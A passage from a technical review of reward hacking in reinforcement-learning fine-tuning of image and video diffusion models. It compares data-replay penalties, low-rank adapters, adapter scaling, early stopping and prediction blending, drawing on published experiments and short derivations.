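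These figures come from runs of 128 updates. Ye and colleagues first tried 256, but people then preferred the original videos to those from DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. Doubling DDRL's training to 256 updates raised its reward slightly, from 0.604 to 0.627 for videos generated from text, and they report no loss of quality in further voting. This at least suggests that DDRL delays hacking, though 256 updates is still a short run.

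They also tested whether DDRL could replace ordinary fine-tuning. One model received 20,000 updates on the high-quality videos and then DDRL, while another went straight from pretraining to DDRL with the same videos as penalty data. The two reached comparable rewards and denoising losses. This is useful for developers who want to fine-tune on good data anyway, but it also shows that the penalty data can teach the model new things, so the improvement over the original model may come partly from the videos.

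NVIDIA used the method in a released model. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes training the two-billion-parameter Cosmos-Predict2.5 for 256 updates with the denoising loss on the fine-tuning data as the penalty. The sum of the three VideoAlign scores rose from 1.23 to 1.74 for videos from text and from 0.24 to 0.45 for videos from an image. None of the three scores fell, and people preferred the trained model's videos on average. The paper says the penalty effectively reduced reward hacking, but these results compare the model only before and after training, so they don't show how much the penalty contributed.

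NVIDIA's documentation for its Cosmos-RL training library now lists both DDRL and Flow-GRPO as deprecated and supports DiffusionNFT instead, but doesn't explain why. Speed may be one reason. *Advantage Weighted Matching* finds that the step-by-step update used by Flow-GRPO and DDRL has noisier training targets than ordinary denoising training. Replacing that update made training 16 to 35 times faster than Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The data penalty doesn't depend on the slower update, so a developer could combine it with a faster method.

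### A test by another team

*Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested roughly this combination. They trained the text-to-image model Z-Image with rank-32 adapters in a DiffusionNFT-style setup, and compared DDRL's data penalty with their default, a weak frozen-model penalty. The images for the data penalty came from a different generator, Qwen-Image-2.

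They measured prompt alignment with DPG-Bench and image quality with several automatic raters, including DeQA. Higher scores are better for both. The combined reward consists of PickScore, HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore.

| Training reward | Reward, default / DDRL | DPG-Bench, default / DDRL | DeQA, default / DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.938 / 0.923 | 79.8 / 81.8 | 3.24 / 3.64 |
| PickScore | 0.842 / 0.814 | 82.8 / 82.8 | 3.71 / 3.77 |
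| HPSv2.1 | 0.377 / 0.330 | 80.4 / 83.5 | 4.05 / 3.41 |
| Combined | 1.456 / 1.384 | 85.8 / 85.1 | 3.87 / 3.74 |

DDRL had a lower reward than the default method in all four settings. Its gain over the original model sampled without guidance was 98% of the default method's on GenEval, 78% on PickScore, 70% on HPSv2.1 and 76% on the combined reward. But it improved all seven quality and alignment measures when the reward was GenEval, and five of the seven when it was PickScore. With HPSv2.1 it improved three and lowered three, and with the combined reward it lowered five.

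Zheng and colleagues rightly call these gains "uneven across settings and metrics". The gains are also hard to interpret because the methods are compared at different reward levels. The results for the combined reward are the most discouraging, since DDRL lost about a quarter of the reward gain and still did worse on most other measures.

There are reasons not to treat this as a clear failure to replicate. Zheng and colleagues tested DDRL as a competitor to their own method. Images from Qwen-Image-2 also pull Z-Image towards another model's style, whereas Ye and colleagues used the base model's own images or the data it had been fine-tuned on. Finally, all the measurements are automatic, and one estimates sharpness from the variation between neighbouring pixels. Both grain and real detail can raise this variation, so a higher value isn't always an improvement.

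A matched-reward comparison that includes DDRL would help. Passaro and colleagues ran one without DDRL, on the same Stable Diffusion model and with a text-rendering reward. Adding DDRL to their protocol would require only generated images for the penalty. A version trained with the same settings but no data penalty would then show how much of the difference comes from replay.

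## Training only a low-rank adapter

A low-rank adapter limits how the weights can change, whereas replay changes the training loss. Adapters don't rule out reward hacking, since the two methods that DDRL outperformed on images very probably used them. They might still make it slower or milder, and some researchers describe them as a form of regularisation.

### What an adapter adds to a layer

Most of an image model's weights are in matrices. A layer multiplies its input by such a matrix, $W_0$, and passes the result on. An adapter replaces $W_0$ with

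$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

- $W_0$ is the pretrained matrix, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. It stays frozen.
- $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and condenses the $n$ input numbers into $r$.
- $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, and turns those $r$ numbers into a change to the layer's output.
- $r$ is the rank, which ranges from 4 to 128 in the image experiments below.
- $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the adapter's strength. It has nothing to do with the $\alpha_t$ of the noise schedule.

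Clark and colleagues leave out the factor $\alpha/r$, which is the same as setting it to 1.

For a layer with 1,536 inputs and 1,536 outputs, a rank-32 adapter has $32 \times 1{,}536$ numbers in each of its two matrices, or 98,304 in total. The layer's full weight matrix has 2,359,296, so the adapter trains 4.2% as many numbers. At rank 8 the share is about 1%.

Training usually starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. The product $BA$ is then zero, so the model at first generates exactly the same images as the pretrained model. The two matrices can't both start at zero, because each one's gradient is multiplied by the other matrix. Both gradients would be zero, and neither matrix would ever change.

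Adapters save memory because they train fewer numbers, and Adam stores a gradient and two running averages for each one. Training still has to store the intermediate results needed to carry a gradient back through the denoising steps. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* that training Stable Diffusion through all 50 steps would take about 1,000 GB of GPU memory. Adapters reduced this to about 500 GB. Gradient checkpointing, which recomputes most intermediate results instead of storing them, then reduced it to 15 GB.

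That work and DRaFT used adapters mainly to save computing resources. *DPOK* (2023), which combines an adapter with a KL penalty, also cites efficient use of computing power. Adapters save further memory when training uses a frozen-model penalty, because switching the adapter off recovers the original model without a second copy of its weights.

### Rank limits the directions of change, not their size

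Take a layer with three inputs and three outputs that passes its input through unchanged, so that $W_0$ is the identity matrix. Add a rank-one adapter with $\alpha/r = 1$:

$$BA = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\50\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\50&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The input $(1, 2, 3)$ now gives $(1, 2, 53)$. The input $(0, 2, 3)$ still gives $(0, 2, 3)$, because $A$ uses only the first number. A change that adds 0.01 to each diagonal entry of $W_0$ has rank three, the highest possible here, but it only turns $(1, 2, 3)$ into $(1.01, 2.02, 3.03)$.

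The rank of a weight change is the number of independent directions it can respond to in the input and affect in the output. Rank doesn't limit how far the output moves along those directions. For example, if the third output controlled surface grain, this rank-one adapter could fill a picture with grain whenever the first input was active.

An adapter can grow large quickly in a real layer too. Adam changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each update, so at a learning rate of 0.0004, 250 updates in the same direction move each entry of $B$ by about 0.1. In a rank-one adapter for the 1,536-wide layer, $B$ then has length $0.1\sqrt{1{,}536}$, or about 3.9. If $A$ has length one, the adapter adds to the output a vector 3.9 times as long as the input's component along $A$.

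Each layer's change has rank $r$, but the combined change to the finished picture is not confined to $r$ directions, because an image model has many adapted layers with nonlinear operations between them and runs them all at every denoising step.

An adapter could still help if it steered training towards harmless changes, but the first update gives no sign of this. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix. Since $B$ starts at zero, the first step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ leaves $A$ alone and sets $B$ to $-\eta\frac{\alpha}{r}GA^\top$. The layer's matrix changes by

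$$\Delta W = -\eta\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2 G A^\top A$$

If the entries of $A$ are independent draws with mean zero and variance $v$, then $A^\top A$ is on average $rv$ times the identity matrix, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta W] = -\frac{\eta\,\alpha^2 v}{r}\,G$$

This is the direction that full training would take. A particular adapter passes on only the part of the gradient that lies along $r$ random input directions, which are chosen without regard to which changes would spoil an image. In later updates $A$ is trained too, and it moves towards the input directions that raise the reward fastest, whether or not the reward is right. Replay, by contrast, most strongly opposes the changes that would do the most damage to predictions on real images.

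### Rank, layers, learning rate and steps

Clark and colleagues used two sets of settings for DRaFT, a small one for most experiments and a large one for human preference rewards.

| Setting | Small runs | Large runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 8 | 32 |
| Learning rate | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |
| Updates | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Images per update | 4 | 16 |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.1 |

An entry of $A$ or $B$ can move by at most about 0.4 in total in a large run, compared with about 0.8 in a small run, even though the large runs use rank 32 instead of rank 8 and make five times as many updates. After the first 100 updates, the learning rate in the large runs falls in proportion to one over the square root of the update number, so the 10,000 updates add up to only about 1,900 at the full rate.

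Learning rate and number of updates are therefore the settings most likely to limit drift, and they need retuning whenever the rank changes. Under plain gradient descent, the average first step scales with $\alpha^2/r$, so cutting the rank from 128 to 8 with $\alpha$ fixed makes it 16 times larger. A developer who lowers the rank for safety could therefore end up changing the model more aggressively.

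Weight decay shrinks every trained number slightly at each update. In full training, this pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their pretrained values. An adapter whose numbers are all zero leaves the pretrained model unchanged, so weight decay on an adapter pulls the model back towards the pretrained one. This pull was weak in DRaFT. In the usual implementation, each update shrinks a number by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay, which adds up to about 8% over a small run and 4% over a large one. Clark and colleagues report that weight decay slightly improved results but wasn't critical. A much stronger decay might limit drift noticeably, but with some loss of reward.

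Clark and colleagues adapted the denoising network's feedforward layers and its cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image. They left the text encoder and image decoder unchanged because adapting them had not improved early results. This is also the cautious choice, since the model can't then change how it encodes the prompt or add texture while decoding, though it can still produce latents that decode into a grainy picture.

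An adapter can be active for only some of the denoising steps. Clark and colleagues trained an adapter through only the last step, then switched it on for different parts of the process. It had to be active for at least 10 to 20 of the 50 steps to change the images much, so training on the last step had also altered the earlier ones. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that switching their adapter off early changed what was in the picture, while switching it off late changed fine detail.

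Developers can block some kinds of hacking by using the adapter at only some of the denoising steps. If a reward tends to produce grain, they can use the adapter for the early steps, which lay out the scene, and the original model for the rest. If it tends to produce giant lettering, it may be safer to adapt only the late steps. *ImageReFL*, described earlier, also uses the original model for the early steps and a tuned one for the late steps, but it has to store two full models. An adapter takes up very little extra space.

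### The case for adapters as a safeguard

The argument that adapters implicitly regularise training is roughly as follows. A pretrained model's knowledge is spread over billions of weights. A low-rank adapter can't overwrite most of it, so the model should keep its ability to draw ordinary scenes. The adapter also can't learn thousands of prompt-specific tricks for raising the reward, so the reward has to rise through a few broad changes, which are more likely to be real improvements.

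*Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (2024) calls adapters "a form of regularization through model parameter preservation" and reports that they converged better than full training. This doesn't tell us whether adapters reduce hacking, because convergence is about raising the reward reliably, and the method also trained on real image-text pairs. *Class-Conditional self-reward mechanism for improved Text-to-Image models* (2024), citing earlier work, says that adapters can avoid catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before.

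The first half of the argument is plausible. The second half depends on what changes reward hacking requires, and many of them look broad and simple. A model can oversaturate colours, add surplus ornament, put a fine grain over every surface and favour large, centred objects in much the same way for every prompt, so these changes probably need few directions. Counting objects correctly, or putting a zebra to the left of a fire hydrant, depends on the prompt and may need many more. A very low rank could therefore block more of the good changes than the bad ones. No one seems to have measured how much rank each kind of change needs, so this is also a guess, but it is at least as plausible as the guess that low rank favours real improvement.

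### Hacking with an adapter

The DRaFT experiments are a useful test because they trained adapters without replay. A round of training in the most efficient version, DRaFT-LV, goes as follows:

1. Draw a prompt and an array of noise, and run all 50 denoising steps with the adapter switched on.
2. Decode the result, score it, and carry the gradient back through the decoder and the last denoising step.
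3. Add a little noise to the finished latent, remove it again in one step, and score the result. Do this twice, and add the gradients to the first one.
4. Update $A$ and $B$ in every adapted layer to raise the score.

Training only a low-rank adapter does not reliably prevent collapse, even in a small run. The models trained on an aesthetic score with 45 animal names collapsed, as described earlier, although training updated only a rank-8 adapter. The small settings use 8,000 images in total, or about 180 per animal, and take about an hour and a half on four TPU chips.

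Its effects also spread beyond the training prompts. In another of these experiments, Clark and colleagues trained an adapter on HPSv2 with the same 45 names, and the style it learned carried over to pictures of other subjects. This is useful when the style is good, but it also means that a small adapter trained on a narrow set of prompts can change the look of everything the model generates.

A third reward rose with the damage that JPEG compression did to an image. When a model trained on this reward was pushed too far, it covered its pictures in strong, fine-grained texture that obscured their content, and it drew an octopus with more than eight arms.

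Prabhudesai and colleagues had a similar experience with AlignProp, their reward-gradient method, which trains adapters on every linear layer of the denoising network. The adapters have about 800,000 parameters, compared with 800 million in the original network. When the researchers backpropagated through all 50 denoising steps, the model collapsed within two passes over the training data and drew the same image for every prompt. Backpropagating through a random number of steps each time fixed this. People then preferred the trained model's images to the original's for quality in 79% of 500 comparisons. Both versions trained adapters, so the improvement came from changing how many steps the gradient passed through.

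A simpler reward makes the limits of adapters even clearer. In *Noise Hypernetworks*, Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025) rewarded SANA-Sprint, a fast image model, for redness, defined as each pixel's red value minus the average of its green and blue values. A plain red rectangle gets the highest reward, and with a rank-128 adapter, the model started producing one after a few training steps. They lowered the learning rate to make the decline slow enough to show, but the images still lost realism as they got redder.

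The reinforcement learning results support the same conclusion. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) reports training runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without the frozen-model penalty. These runs very probably used rank-32 adapters, as the released models do. The last two columns use DrawBench prompts.

| Training reward | Target reward, before / after | DeQA (image quality), before / after | ImageReward, before / after |
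|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 / 0.95 | 4.07 / 2.77 | 0.87 / 0.44 |
| Legible text | 0.59 / 0.93 | 4.07 / 3.66 | 0.87 / 0.58 |
| PickScore | 21.72 / 23.41 | 4.07 / 4.16 | 0.87 / 1.24 |

Training on GenEval and on legible text damaged the images badly. Training on PickScore reduced the model to a single style, and different starting noises gave nearly identical pictures, although the training seems harmless in this table. An adapter of this size evidently did not prevent either kind of hacking.

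*Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) follows Flow-GRPO's setup and also trains an adapter on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but reports no indication of reward hacking in its images. Whether an adapter run leads to reward hacking seems to depend mostly on the reward, the training method and the length of the run.

### Comparisons with full training and between ranks

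All of this shows that adapters don't prevent reward hacking, but they could still reduce it compared with full training. Testing that requires comparing runs at the same reward that differ only in whether they train an adapter or the full model.

Prabhudesai and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison of adapters with full training. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 for 100 epochs both ways. The average reward, reported at ten times the usual HPSv2 scale, rose from 2.74 to 3.30 with adapters and to 3.09 when they trained the whole denoising network. The adapter's gain was 60% larger, which counts against the idea that adapters restrain the optimiser. But the paper doesn't report held-out reward, drift or diversity for the two versions, so the extra reward could have come from better images or from more hacking.

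The comparison may also be unfair to full training, which might have matched or beaten the adapter at a lower learning rate. Prabhudesai and colleagues give a single learning rate of 0.001 for all their experiments, and a rate that suits an adapter is usually too high for a full matrix. In the earlier example, 250 consistent updates could make a rank-one adapter add up to 3.9 times the part of the input that $A$ reads, or about 19 times if $A$ grew as consistently as $B$. The same updates to the full matrix could add up to 154 times the input, because changes to all 2.4 million entries can reinforce one another.

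Training all of a model's parameters can also lead to reward hacking. *DiT-Air* (2025) describes training all the parameters of an image model on HPSv2 with a method similar to DRaFT. HPSv2 sometimes gave very high scores to poor images, and early stopping was needed to limit the damage. But this was a different model with different prompts, so it is hard to say whether an adapter would have done better.

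Differences between training methods can easily obscure the effect of an adapter in comparisons of runs from different teams. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) compared two models trained on ImageReward from the same base. Their held-out HPSv2 scores were almost the same, 24.4 for DRaFT and 24.5 for the paper's own method, but their diversity scores were 27.4 and 37.2 respectively, down from 56.5 for the base model. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of DRaFT with ReFL has the same problem, because the two methods differed in much more than the adapter.

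Eyring and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on the effect of rank. They trained adapters for SANA-Sprint in two ways, using a combination of ImageReward, HPSv2.1, PickScore and CLIPScore as the reward and GenEval as a held-out test. Direct fine-tuning adapts the image model itself. Their own method, HyperNoise, uses the same kind of adapter to adjust the starting noise, which the frozen image model then turns into a picture, and penalises large adjustments.

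| Rank | GenEval, direct fine-tuning | GenEval, HyperNoise |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 64 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 128 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Direct fine-tuning lowered the held-out score at every rank, with the largest drop at the lowest rank. If a lower rank were a stronger safeguard, the drop should have been smallest there. GenEval uses 553 prompts, with four images per prompt here, so the 0.01 gap between ranks 64 and 128 could easily be chance. The 0.08 gap between ranks 8 and 128 is too large to explain that way, though repeating the training might give a different result.

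I would not conclude from this that low rank causes hacking.

 

Eyring and colleagues don't give the target reward at each rank, so the rank-8 model may have been optimized further. If they kept $\alpha$ at 256, the value they used for rank 128, the lower ranks would have taken larger steps, although gradient clipping would have reduced the difference. The low-rank model may also have lacked the directions it needed for prompt-specific improvements and raised its reward in cruder ways.

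The right-hand column gives more evidence of what does protect a model. At rank 128, both methods used the same optimiser, learning rate, batch size and rewards, and about the same number of passes over the prompts. Direct fine-tuning lowered GenEval to 0.67, while HyperNoise raised it to 0.75. The gap was wider when the models generated images in four steps instead of one. Direct fine-tuning then scored 0.62 and HyperNoise 0.77, compared with 0.73 for the original model. HyperNoise has a penalty and can only produce images that the frozen model would generate from some starting noise. Those restrictions, rather than the size of the adapter, must explain most of the difference.

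In *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) also varied the rank. Their method, P-GRAFT, generates $M$ images with the original model, keeps the $K$ with the highest rewards, and trains a model to imitate partly denoised versions of them. The trained model handles the early denoising steps and the original model does the rest. The mean reward hardly changed between ranks 4 and 10.

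We can learn little about hacking from this, partly because the range is narrow and partly because a mean reward doesn't show whether images are good or exploits. The method also has a limited effect on the model. It keeps a fraction $K/M$ of the images on average, and it can't keep any particular image with a probability above one. Even a model that imitates the kept images perfectly is therefore at most $M/K$ times as likely to produce a given image as before. If the method keeps the best 10 of 100, a picture that the original model draws once in 22,000 attempts will still appear at most once in 2,200. The experiment couldn't have shown whether rank affects hacking, because there was so little room for hacking at any rank.

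None of these experiments isolates the adapter's effect on reward hacking. To do that, an experiment would train the same model on the same reward with full training and with adapters of, say, rank 4, 32 and 128, tuning the learning rate separately for each. It would then compare the results using Passaro and colleagues' matched-reward protocol. Until someone does this, developers should treat rank as a setting that affects training cost and how much the model can learn, and use other methods to prevent reward hacking.

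### Evidence from language models

Researchers have compared adapters with full training much more thoroughly in language models. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that models trained with adapters learned less programming and mathematics than fully trained models, but kept more of their earlier abilities. This was supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate given texts, so there was no reward to hack.

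With reinforcement learning, adapters seem to lose less performance relative to full training. According to *Structure Over Scale* (2026), *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) found that a rank-16 adapter matched full training once the settings were tuned. An adapter that can reach the same reward as full training doesn't limit the reward, which is consistent with the AlignProp result for images.

The evidence on rank is mixed. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) varied the rank from 8 to 128 on school mathematics problems, and the mean reward stayed between 0.824 and 0.844. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026), rank 256 helped two general models learn but destabilised a model specialised in mathematics, and a smaller model nearly collapsed. *Structure Over Scale* also found that high ranks can cause an abrupt collapse, which *LoRA Without Regret* had not found, and attributes the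 disagreement to the combination of batch size, learning-rate schedule and length of training. These collapses are failures of optimisation in which the reward falls, so a developer would notice them at once, whereas reward hacking is harder to notice because the reward rises.

Reinforcement learning may also cause less forgetting than supervised training, with or without an adapter. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites work by the *RL's Razor* (2025) team as finding that reinforcement learning changes a language model's internal representations less. If the same holds for image models, little forgetting after reinforcement learning with an adapter isn't necessarily evidence that the adapter helped.

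Even firm evidence that adapters reduce forgetting wouldn't show that they reduce reward hacking. Forgetting is the loss of abilities that training didn't exercise, and it shows up on prompts unrelated to the reward. Reward hacking happens on the prompts used in training, and it requires only that the reward model give a bad image a high score. The language-model experiments also mostly reward correct answers to math problems, where a bad result is much less likely to get a high score than it is with images.

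Reward hacking and forgetting can occur separately. If an adapter adds heavy ornament only when the prompt contains "highly detailed", testing the model's old abilities on other prompts would show no forgetting. Conversely, a model trained on an accurate reward for product photographs may get better at them but lose its ability to draw maps.

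## Scaling the adapter down or stopping early

An adapter of any rank stays separate from the pretrained weights, so a developer who has trained it too far can reduce its effect afterwards. The two main alternatives to this *adapter scaling* are going back to an earlier checkpoint and training again with a penalty.

### Choosing the strength after training

A scaled adapter changes a layer's matrix to

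$$W = W_0 + s\,\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $s = 0$ gives the pretrained model and $s = 1$ the fully trained one. The multiplier belongs on the product $BA$. Multiplying both $A$ and $B$ by 0.5 would leave only a quarter of the adapter.

The procedure needs a single training run:

1. Train the adapter, saving a checkpoint at regular intervals.
2. Load the final adapter at $s = 0$, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and generate images for the same prompts from the same starting noise.
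3. At each value, measure the target reward, a held-out reward, drift and diversity.
4. Rule out any value that loses more diversity than the application can tolerate. Of the rest, take the one with the highest held-out reward, then try finer steps around it.
5. Confirm the choice on new prompts with blind votes or a second held-out reward, since the first one helped to choose $s$ and is no longer independent.

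Early stopping works the same way, with checkpoints in place of values of $s$. It needs no extra training either, and adapters are small enough that saving dozens of them takes little space. Scaling is more flexible because $s$ can take any value and can differ between prompts, such as low for a simple drawing and high for an ornate painting. Clark and colleagues suggest that users could adjust $s$ much as they already adjust the strength of classifier-free guidance.

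A penalty takes much more compute to tune, because each weight needs its own training run. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tried eight weights between 0.1 and 50. Each run took four hours on eight H100 GPUs, so one sweep took 256 GPU-hours, and they needed a sweep for every combination of model and reward. The best weight differed between models. With PickScore as the reward, SDXL produced good images at a weight of 10, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1.

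All three approaches still require generating and scoring images for each candidate. Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 5.46 seconds per image in *Diffusion Blend* (Cheng, Doudi and colleagues, 2025). At that speed, the 16,384 images per model in Passaro and colleagues' protocol would take about 25 hours, not much less than the 32 GPU-hours that one of those training runs took. It makes sense to narrow down $s$ with a few hundred images and run the full protocol only on the two or three best candidates.

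### DRaFT's comparison of three remedies

Clark and colleagues compared the three approaches on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained on HPSv2 with DRaFT-LV and used PickScore as the held-out reward. To test scaling and early stopping, they evaluated different multipliers and checkpoints from a training run. To test the penalty, they trained several models with different penalty weights, and each model took about eight hours on 16 TPU chips.

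They present the results as a graph, without a table of scores, and conclude that scaling was more effective than either alternative. They also scaled the adapter of their model trained on three rewards by 0.75 before generating sample images, to reduce overfitting.

The result covers one model and one pair of rewards, which may share errors. The penalty was also limited to the squared difference between the two models' noise predictions at the last denoising step. Little noise remains by then, so the two predictions can be close whatever the picture shows. Such a penalty might discourage grain, but it does little to stop the model from generating the same scene every time.

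A penalty that covers more of the denoising process can work much better. In *Flow-GRPO*, adding a tuned penalty to the GenEval run left the GenEval score unchanged but raised the final DeQA image-quality score from 2.77 to 4.01. So DRaFT's experiment doesn't show that scaling the adapter down beats frozen-model penalties in general.

*DiT-Air* reports that early stopping reduced structural artifacts and improved prompt matching after training on HPSv2, but it does not compare early stopping with scaling the adapter down. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that stopping before the model collapses does not address the causes of reward hacking. The same is true of scaling, since both methods only limit how far the model follows a faulty reward.

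Stopping early helps only if the improvements come before the damage. In Passaro and colleagues' GenEval run, diversity fell sharply in the first 30 training steps, so a developer would have had to stop almost immediately.

### What scaling minimises

Jena and colleagues give a theoretical interpretation of scaling. Let $\Delta$ be the full change that the adapter makes to the weights, and let $u$ be any other change from the pretrained weights. Let $f(u)$ be the loss that reward training minimises, which is the negative of the average reward. Suppose training has reached a minimum at $u = \Delta$ and the loss is quadratic around it:

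$$f(u) \approx f(\Delta) + (u-\Delta)^\top H_r\,(u-\Delta)$$

Here $H_r$ is half the matrix of second derivatives of the reward loss at the trained weights. Now add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, with strength $a$ and the same matrix:

$$\min_u\;\; (u-\Delta)^\top H_r\,(u-\Delta) + a\,u^\top H_r\,u$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$H_r(u-\Delta) + a H_r u = 0, \qquad\text{which}\qquad u = \frac{\Delta}{1+a}$$

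satisfies. Scaling the adapter by $s = 1/(1+a)$ therefore gives the same weights as training with this penalty would have done.

With $a = 1$, the best solution is the adapter scaled to half. This halves the distance to the minimum, so the loss exceeds its minimum by a quarter as much as at the start. The halved adapter therefore keeps 75% of the reward gain, with a quarter of the full adapter's squared distance from the pretrained weights. In general, scaling the adapter by $s$ keeps $1-(1-s)^2$ of the gain and $s^2$ of the squared distance.

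| Adapter scale $s$ | Penalty strength $a$ | Reward gain kept | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 44% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 1/3 | 94% | 56% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

A short distance in weights doesn't guarantee similar images, so scaling may be less useful than this suggests. The penalty in the derivation weights each change by the curvature of the *reward* loss, not by how far the images move from the pretrained model's, so changes that don't affect the reward add no penalty. If an OCR reward ignores backgrounds, for example, the model can lose its backgrounds with no penalty. Scaling the adapter by half would still halve the weight change responsible, but the derivation doesn't imply that half the backgrounds would come back. The pull of replay depends instead on the curvature of the denoising loss.

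Jena and colleagues state the result as an ordinary L2 penalty, which penalizes all directions in weight space equally, but their proof uses the curvature-weighted penalty. The two can have quite different effects. For example, with a penalty strength of 1 and two directions with curvatures of 9 and 1, an ordinary L2 penalty keeps $9/(9+1)$, or 90%, of the change in the steep direction and $1/(1+1)$, or 50%, in the shallow one, while scaling keeps 50% of both.

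Early stopping is closer to the ordinary L2 penalty. Suppose each training step covers half the remaining distance in a steep direction and 5% of it in a shallow one. After five steps, the model has made 97% of the steep change and 23% of the shallow one. If oversaturated colour is the quickest way to raise the reward, an early checkpoint will have nearly all the extra saturation and few of the slower improvements, whereas a scaled adapter will have the same fraction of each. This might explain why scaling did better in DRaFT's comparison. Early stopping could do better if the quick gains are real and the slow ones are exploits.

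The derivation also assumes that training has reached the reward's peak and that the loss is quadratic all the way back to the pretrained model. Neither assumption is likely to hold. At the peak, the model would generate only the top-scoring image for each prompt, so if a model is still usable, its training probably stopped well short of the peak.

### Reward against diversity

Jena and colleagues also ran experiments comparing adapter scaling to the frozen-model penalty. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL on PickScore and on HPSv2, then plotted the target reward against several measures of closeness to the original model. They computed those measures from 50 images for each of 40 complex prompts.

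Besides FID, they used *recall*, which estimates how much of the original model's range the new model still covers, and a *spectral distance* they devised. The spectral distance compares how much each set of image features varies along its main directions of variation. Unlike FID, it is unaffected by a shift in the average image, so a new style doesn't count as lost variety.

Scaling tended to preserve more diversity than the penalty at a given reward in the models trained on PickScore, while the penalty seemed to preserve more in those trained on HPSv2. For the PickScore models, scaling was competitive on FID but had low recall and a larger spectral distance, especially with SDXL. Scaling may therefore bring the typical image back towards the original without restoring the full range of images.

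The HPSv2 result and DRaFT's seem to conflict, but both may be right. Clark and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 and found scaling better, but they judged success by PickScore, which doesn't measure variety. Jena and colleagues plotted diversity against the reward used in training. A scaled model could score higher on PickScore and still produce less varied images.

The penalty may have been at a disadvantage in both papers. Jena and colleagues' formula sums it over all denoising steps, but they computed gradients only through the last step, which makes it about as narrow as DRaFT's. The breakdown of Stable Diffusion 1.4 at high penalty weights was also probably a failure of optimisation, because a stronger pull towards the pretrained model should leave the new model closer to it.

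The diversity measurements are also rough, since they use Inception's features and only 2,000 images per model. With evidence this limited, a reversal between two rewards can't reliably show which remedy is better in general, so it makes sense to test both on one's own reward.

### Blending predictions instead of weights

More recent work adjusts the strength of reward training by mixing the two models' predictions. At each denoising step, both models process the same half-finished image, and the sampler uses

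$$\hat{v} = (1-w)\,v_{\text{pre}} + w\,v_\theta$$

where $v$ is the predicted velocity. With an adapter, this means running the network twice, once with the adapter off and once with it on. Scaling the weights is different, because the network's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights.

Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, show that $w$ acts like a change in the KL penalty. Blending the predictions aims at a distribution proportional to $p_{\text{pre}}^{1-w}\,p_\theta^{\,w}$. If training has reached the optimum, $p_\theta$ is proportional to $p_{\text{pre}}\exp(r/\beta)$, so

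$$p_{\text{pre}}^{1-w}\left(p_{\text{pre}}\,e^{r/\beta}\right)^{w} = p_{\text{pre}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta/w}\right)$$

Setting $w = 0.5$ therefore corresponds to doubling the penalty strength $\beta$ without retraining. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that blended sampling doesn't follow this distribution exactly and that GRPO's optimum doesn't have this form.

The method was tested on a Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium model trained with GRPO to draw legible text. The percentages here are relative to the changes at $w = 1$.

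| $w$ | Text accuracy | Share of gain | Aesthetic score | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.543 | 0% | 5.40 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.785 | 71% | 5.28 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0.838 | 86% | 5.25 | 75% |
| 1.0 | 0.886 | 100% | 5.20 | 100% |
| 2.8 | 0.930 | 113% | 5.00 | 200% |

The gains at $w = 0.4$ and $w = 0.6$ are close to the 64% and 84% that the quadratic formula gives for a scaled adapter. But the damage shrinks much less than it would if it were proportional to the squared distance. At $w = 0.6$, 36% of the aesthetic loss would then remain, but the model still has 75% of it. Turning down the strength helped here, but it reduced the damage by only a slightly larger percentage than it reduced the gain.

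Text accuracy also keeps rising beyond $w = 1$, which suggests that training had not reached the reward's peak. Jin and colleagues mostly scale the adapter up, to strengthen the effect of training. Raising $w$ from 1.0 to 2.8 doubles the aesthetic loss and makes the gain in accuracy 13% larger, so anyone using high values should check for hacking again.

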